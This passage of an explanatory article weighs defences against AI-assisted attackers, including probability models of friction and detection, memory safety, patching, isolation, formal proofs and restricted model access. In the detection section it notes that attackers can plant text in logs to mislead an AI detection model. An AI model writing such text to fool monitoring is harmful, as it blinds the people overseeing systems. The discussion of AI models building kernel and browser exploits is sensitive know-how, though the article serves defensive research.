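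Events outside OpenAI support the advice. Ars Technica's *Linux bitten by second severe vulnerability in as many weeks* (2026) describes Dirty Frag, a flaw that lets ordinary users take full control of a server. Exploit code leaked three days earlier worked reliably on virtually every Linux distribution. Anyone with an account and a copy of that code could take over a server without AI or much money.

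The advice may even be too mild. OpenAI's agents attacked the latest kernel, so even a fully patched machine would have been exposed to their exploits. Such machines were protected because few people could use the model. Switching to another operating system may not help either, since Carlini and colleagues report similar local exploits for most of the other major ones.

Once a capable attacker has an account on the machine, an owner who follows the advice can no longer rely on limits the machine itself enforces, such as file permissions. Limits enforced elsewhere still help. The owner can restrict who may log in, and other systems can refuse requests from the machine.

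### Three layers and 5,000 attempts

How well friction protects a system depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. Suppose a system has three independent layers of defence, and each lets through one attempt in ten. The chance that an attempt gets through all three is *p* = 0.1³ = 0.001, and the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A person who gives up after 20 attempts succeeds about 2% of the time, while a program that makes 5,000 attempts succeeds about 99% of the time.

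A fourth layer of the same kind would cut the program's chance of success to 39%, but 50,000 attempts would bring it back to 99%. Each new layer of friction multiplies the number of attempts needed by ten, and the attacker can respond by buying ten times as much computing.

Friction is much more useful when failed attempts can be detected. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1% chance (*d*) of alerting someone who ends the attack for good. The attacker then gets about 100 attempts on average, however long the program could keep trying. The chance of success is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*), or about 9%. The fourth layer would lower it to about 1%, and extra computing would not raise it again.

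These figures assume that the attacker has to pass all three layers in one attempt. But an attacker can often pass the first layer, keep that progress, and start on the second. Getting through all three then takes 30 attempts on average instead of 1,000.

| Attacker | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 20 attempts, no detection | 2% |
| 5,000 attempts, no detection | 99% |
| 5,000 attempts, 1% detection | 9% |
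| The same, but keeps each layer already passed | 77% |

The kernel exploits that combined several flaws worked step by step, using one flaw to find where something was in memory and another to change it.

The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing service where two layers were missing at once. The flaw let anyone on the internet overflow a block of memory. Compilers often place a secret value beside such a block, and the program stops if the value changes. FreeBSD's compiler setting added this protection only to functions with arrays of characters, and this block held integers. FreeBSD also does not randomise where its kernel loads. The attacker still needed an identifier with about 4.3 billion possible values, but the server revealed most of the information needed to work it out. Someone reading the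 source code might have assumed that the usual protections made the flaw harmless.

Even a few such places make an attacker much more likely to succeed. If one attempt in a hundred reaches code where all three layers are missing, each attempt has about a 1.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds then rises from about 2% to about 20%.

Attempts may not be independent either, which usually favours the defender. Suppose each layer has a hole in one system out of ten and can't be breached in the other nine. With three such independent layers, one system in a thousand is open to attack, and even 5,000 attempts on any other system will fail. An attacker who tries 5,000 different systems will almost certainly find an open one, but an attacker who wants a particular clinic's files will probably fail.

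Detection works only on attempts that the defender can see. An attacker can install the same software on a private machine and practise there without setting off any alarm. OpenAI's agents developed their kernel exploits this way, in virtual machines. Detection is more useful against attackers who are guessing passwords or moving through an unfamiliar network, because they have to do this on the defender's systems.

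### Measured effects

*SoK* grades the evidence for 15 proposed defences as strong, moderate or weak. A strong grade requires a measured improvement in security in wide deployment, confirmed over several years or by a second organisation. A moderate grade requires only a measured result on real software. Evidence that meets neither standard, or that comes only from a vendor of the defence, is weak.

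| Defence | How it limits an attacker | Main measurement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Hard barrier to most memory errors | Share of memory flaws in Android fell from 76% to below 20% | Strong |
| Smaller attack surface | Hard barrier around removed code | 50% to 85% of a kernel's attack surface removed | Moderate |
| Automatic updates | Hard barrier to each flaw once fixed | Half of vulnerable machines fixed in 27 days, against 41 | Moderate |
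| Compartments | Hard barrier if the boundary has no flaw | Reports of one kind of browser flaw fell from 9 to 2 | Moderate |
| Least privilege | Hard barrier if no combination of rights gets round it | None | Weak |
| AI-assisted detection | Limits the number of attempts | 80% of one product's detections were correct | Weak |
| Formal verification with AI | Hard barrier within the proof's assumptions | No-crash proofs for 239 entry points | Weak |
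| Restricted access to models | Friction | None | Weak |

The defences with the best evidence mostly remove flaws or close off parts of a system, so they do not rely on the attacker giving up. The grades describe how well each defence has been measured, so a defence with a weak grade may still work.

### Fewer flaws to find

A *memory-safe language*, such as Rust, checks memory use so that ordinary code cannot write outside the space set aside for it. Written in such a language, the clinic's preview feature would have rejected the 5,000-character title or stopped with an error. An attacker might still crash the server, but could not overwrite neighbouring memory.

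The Android figures cover 2019 to 2025 and come from Google, which develops Android. They give memory flaws as a share of all flaws, so the fall in the number of memory flaws depends on how the number of other flaws changed. In 2019 there were 76 memory flaws for every 24 others. If the number of other flaws stayed the same, a share of 20% means that memory flaws fell from 76 to 6, or by 92%. If other flaws tripled, memory flaws fell by 76%.

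Most of this evidence concerns new code, while the severe flaws that people now report more often are in old code. According to *SoK*, the largest C programs that language models have translated into safe Rust are a few thousand lines long, while the Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines. Memory-safe programs also contain sections where programmers switch off the checks, for example to control hardware. Mythos Preview found a flaw in one such section of the software that keeps virtual machines apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit. Memory safety also does not prevent flaws such as a login page that lets people in without a password.

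Owners can also remove code they don't need. The measurement in the table comes from a 2013 study of Linux kernels built with only the features a particular system used. *SoK* adds that Anthropic used its own model to remove a fifth of the code an outsider can reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access.

Blocking an optional part of a system can give its owners more time to patch a flaw there. Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that Xint Code found in 2026, was in an optional part of the kernel. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, advised system owners to install the fix within 24 hours if untrusted programs could reach that part. Owners who had already blocked the part could patch at their normal pace.

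Removing code may leave many flaws that an attacker can use. If a kernel has 1,000 usable flaws spread evenly through its code, removing 85% of the code leaves 150. OpenAI's agents still produced 21 root exploits on the hardened kernel with its reduced attack surface.

Updates remove flaws one at a time. In a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, a typical machine was patched after 27 days with silent updates and 41 days with manual ones. If attackers have an exploit half a day after the fix is released, those machines are exposed for 26.5 and 40.5 days respectively. Silent updates therefore shorten the exposure by two weeks, but attackers still have almost four.

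Many organisations delay updates because they fear breaking something. In a study of automated security updates to the libraries that projects use, 3% broke the build and 65% were accepted. Fixes can also be incomplete. *SoK* cites a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% did not completely remove the flaw.

### Containing an intruder

*Compartmentalisation* divides a system so that an attacker who takes over one part cannot reach the others. Chrome's Site Isolation runs pages from different websites in separate processes, which the operating system keeps apart. A malicious page that takes over its own process should then be unable to read a bank page open in another tab.

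From 2014 to 2018, people reported 94 Chrome bugs of the kind that Site Isolation should contain. Reports later fell from 9 to 2 within six months. If the two counts cover equal periods and the reports are independent, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Researchers may also have looked less for these bugs once the bugs were worth less to an attacker. The result is encouraging but much weaker evidence than the six years of Android data.

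Boundaries between websites can also fail. With help from researchers, Mythos Preview extended one browser exploit so that a malicious site could read another site's data. In another case, they combined the exploit with two further attacks to let a web page write directly to the operating system's kernel. Carlini and colleagues do not name the browsers, so neither case tests Site Isolation in particular.

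Isolation worked better against Copy Fail. Many cloud services run their customers' programs in *containers*, which look like separate machines but share one kernel. Anyone who takes over that kernel can reach every container. Firecracker gives each customer a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and gVisor puts a separate layer in front of the shared kernel to handle most of a program's requests. Bugcrowd reported that Copy Fail did not affect systems behind either tool. OpenAI recommends both to limit the damage from a successful exploit. Both tools rely on a smaller piece of software than the shared kernel to keep customers separate, but that software can also have flaws.

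*Least privilege* means giving each person or program only the rights it needs. Security experts widely recommend it, but *SoK* found no study that measured an effect on security. The Heat-ray study came close, but it calculated where an intruder could go without measuring whether break-ins became rarer or less damaging.

Least privilege is still worth having without that measurement, because a right that nobody holds cannot become part of a dangerous combination. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman includes forgotten permissions in his case for urgent action. He says AI makes such longstanding gaps easier to find, though BloodHound was already finding them in 2016.

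Detection could provide the limit on attempts that made such a difference in the calculation. One vendor reports that 80% of its AI system's detections were correct over 120 days of use, but this figure does not measure how many attacks the system missed. In a separate test, AI triage missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts in one scenario. If 40% of the alerts in the three-layer example went unnoticed, the attacker's chance of success would rise from 9% to 14%. Attackers can also write text into the logs that a detection model reads, and *SoK* cites a study in which such text misled a model.

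### Proofs and their edges

Unlike a test, which checks one input, a proof can cover every possible input. Suppose the clinic's developers want to prove that the corrected preview code never writes more than 64 characters into its block of memory. For any title length *n*, there are two cases. If *n* > 64, the code rejects the file and writes nothing. If *n* ≤ 64, it writes *n* characters, which fit. Since no counterexample exists, an attacker won't find one even by trying a trillion files. Formal verification applies this reasoning to a whole program and uses software to check every step.

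The guarantee covers only the statement that the developers proved. Anthropic used language models to produce no-crash proofs for 123 libraries, but the proofs cover only inputs up to a certain size. This limit matters because some flaws appear only on very large inputs. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw appeared only when a single video frame contained 65,536 slices, while normal frames have a handful. A proof for frames with up to 1,000 slices could have been correct without ruling out the flaw.

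A proof also relies on assumptions about everything outside it. A verified file server might assume that the disk stores either a whole record or nothing. If an unverified storage library can save half a record during a power failure, the server may later read corrupt data, even though every step of the proof is correct. *SoK* cites a 2017 study of verified distributed systems by Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues as evidence that verified systems have failed mostly at their unverified interfaces.

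These edges attract attackers because searching inside the proved part is not worthwhile. Language models may be well suited to searching the edges, since they can read one component's guarantees and test whether the next component complies with them. Cryptography has a similar weakness. Mythos Preview found implementation flaws in widely used cryptographic libraries that could let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages, although the mathematics behind the algorithms was unaffected.

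Models can help defenders write proofs too, but they still do poorly at producing code, a specification and a proof together, according to a benchmark cited in *SoK*. For now, developers can use proofs for small, critical components and need other defences around those components.

### Keeping the strongest models from attackers

AI companies can also try to limit attackers by restricting access to their models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners and open-source developers, so that they could secure important software before similar models became widely available. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber in much the same way and, according to Hardwareluxx, plans to widen access only much later.

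Restricting access to a model slows attackers but doesn't stop them, because they can wait, steal access or use another model. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about four months to over a year. Restricted models also keep improving. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber solved 48.5% of ExploitGym's tasks, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Restricting access can therefore keep the newest skills from most attackers at any given time, even though each skill later spreads.

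The delay helps only if defenders use it to install fixes. GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits, arrived about four months after Anthropic's partners got access. Almost three months after that, in early November, maintainers had acted on only about 12% of Anthropic's reports, though some of the reports were recent. Large companies that searched and fixed their own code probably gained much more from the head start than volunteer maintainers.

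Access can also be restricted by checking users' identities, but *SoK* found no measured effect on misuse. Restrictions are also likely to matter less once a flaw is public. OpenAI expects that, within a few years, less capable models may also be able to write exploits for disclosed flaws. Defenders who rely on restricted access therefore need to install fixes quickly.

### No test against an AI attacker

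As of November 2026, *SoK* had found no study that tested any of these defences against an attacker using a language model. For example, the Android data count the flaws people reported, and the update study measures how fast fixes reached machines, but neither shows how much harder the defence makes an AI agent's work.

OpenAI's run on the hardened kernel comes closest to such a test. It produced far fewer exploits than the run on the standard kernel, but OpenAI changed several things at once, including the kernel and the budget, so nobody can tell how much any one protection contributed. The Linux kernel withstood remote attacks by Mythos Preview, but that result has a similar limitation, and stronger models have appeared since April.

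A better experiment would give the same agent the same flaws and budget, with one protection switched on in half of the runs. Researchers could start with ExploitGym's 898 patched flaws. They would need to repeat the runs at several budgets, such as $10, $100 and $1,000, to tell whether the protection is friction or a hard barrier. If it is friction, the agent's success rate should keep rising as the budget grows. If it is a hard barrier, the success rate should level off at the share of systems where the barrier's premises are false.
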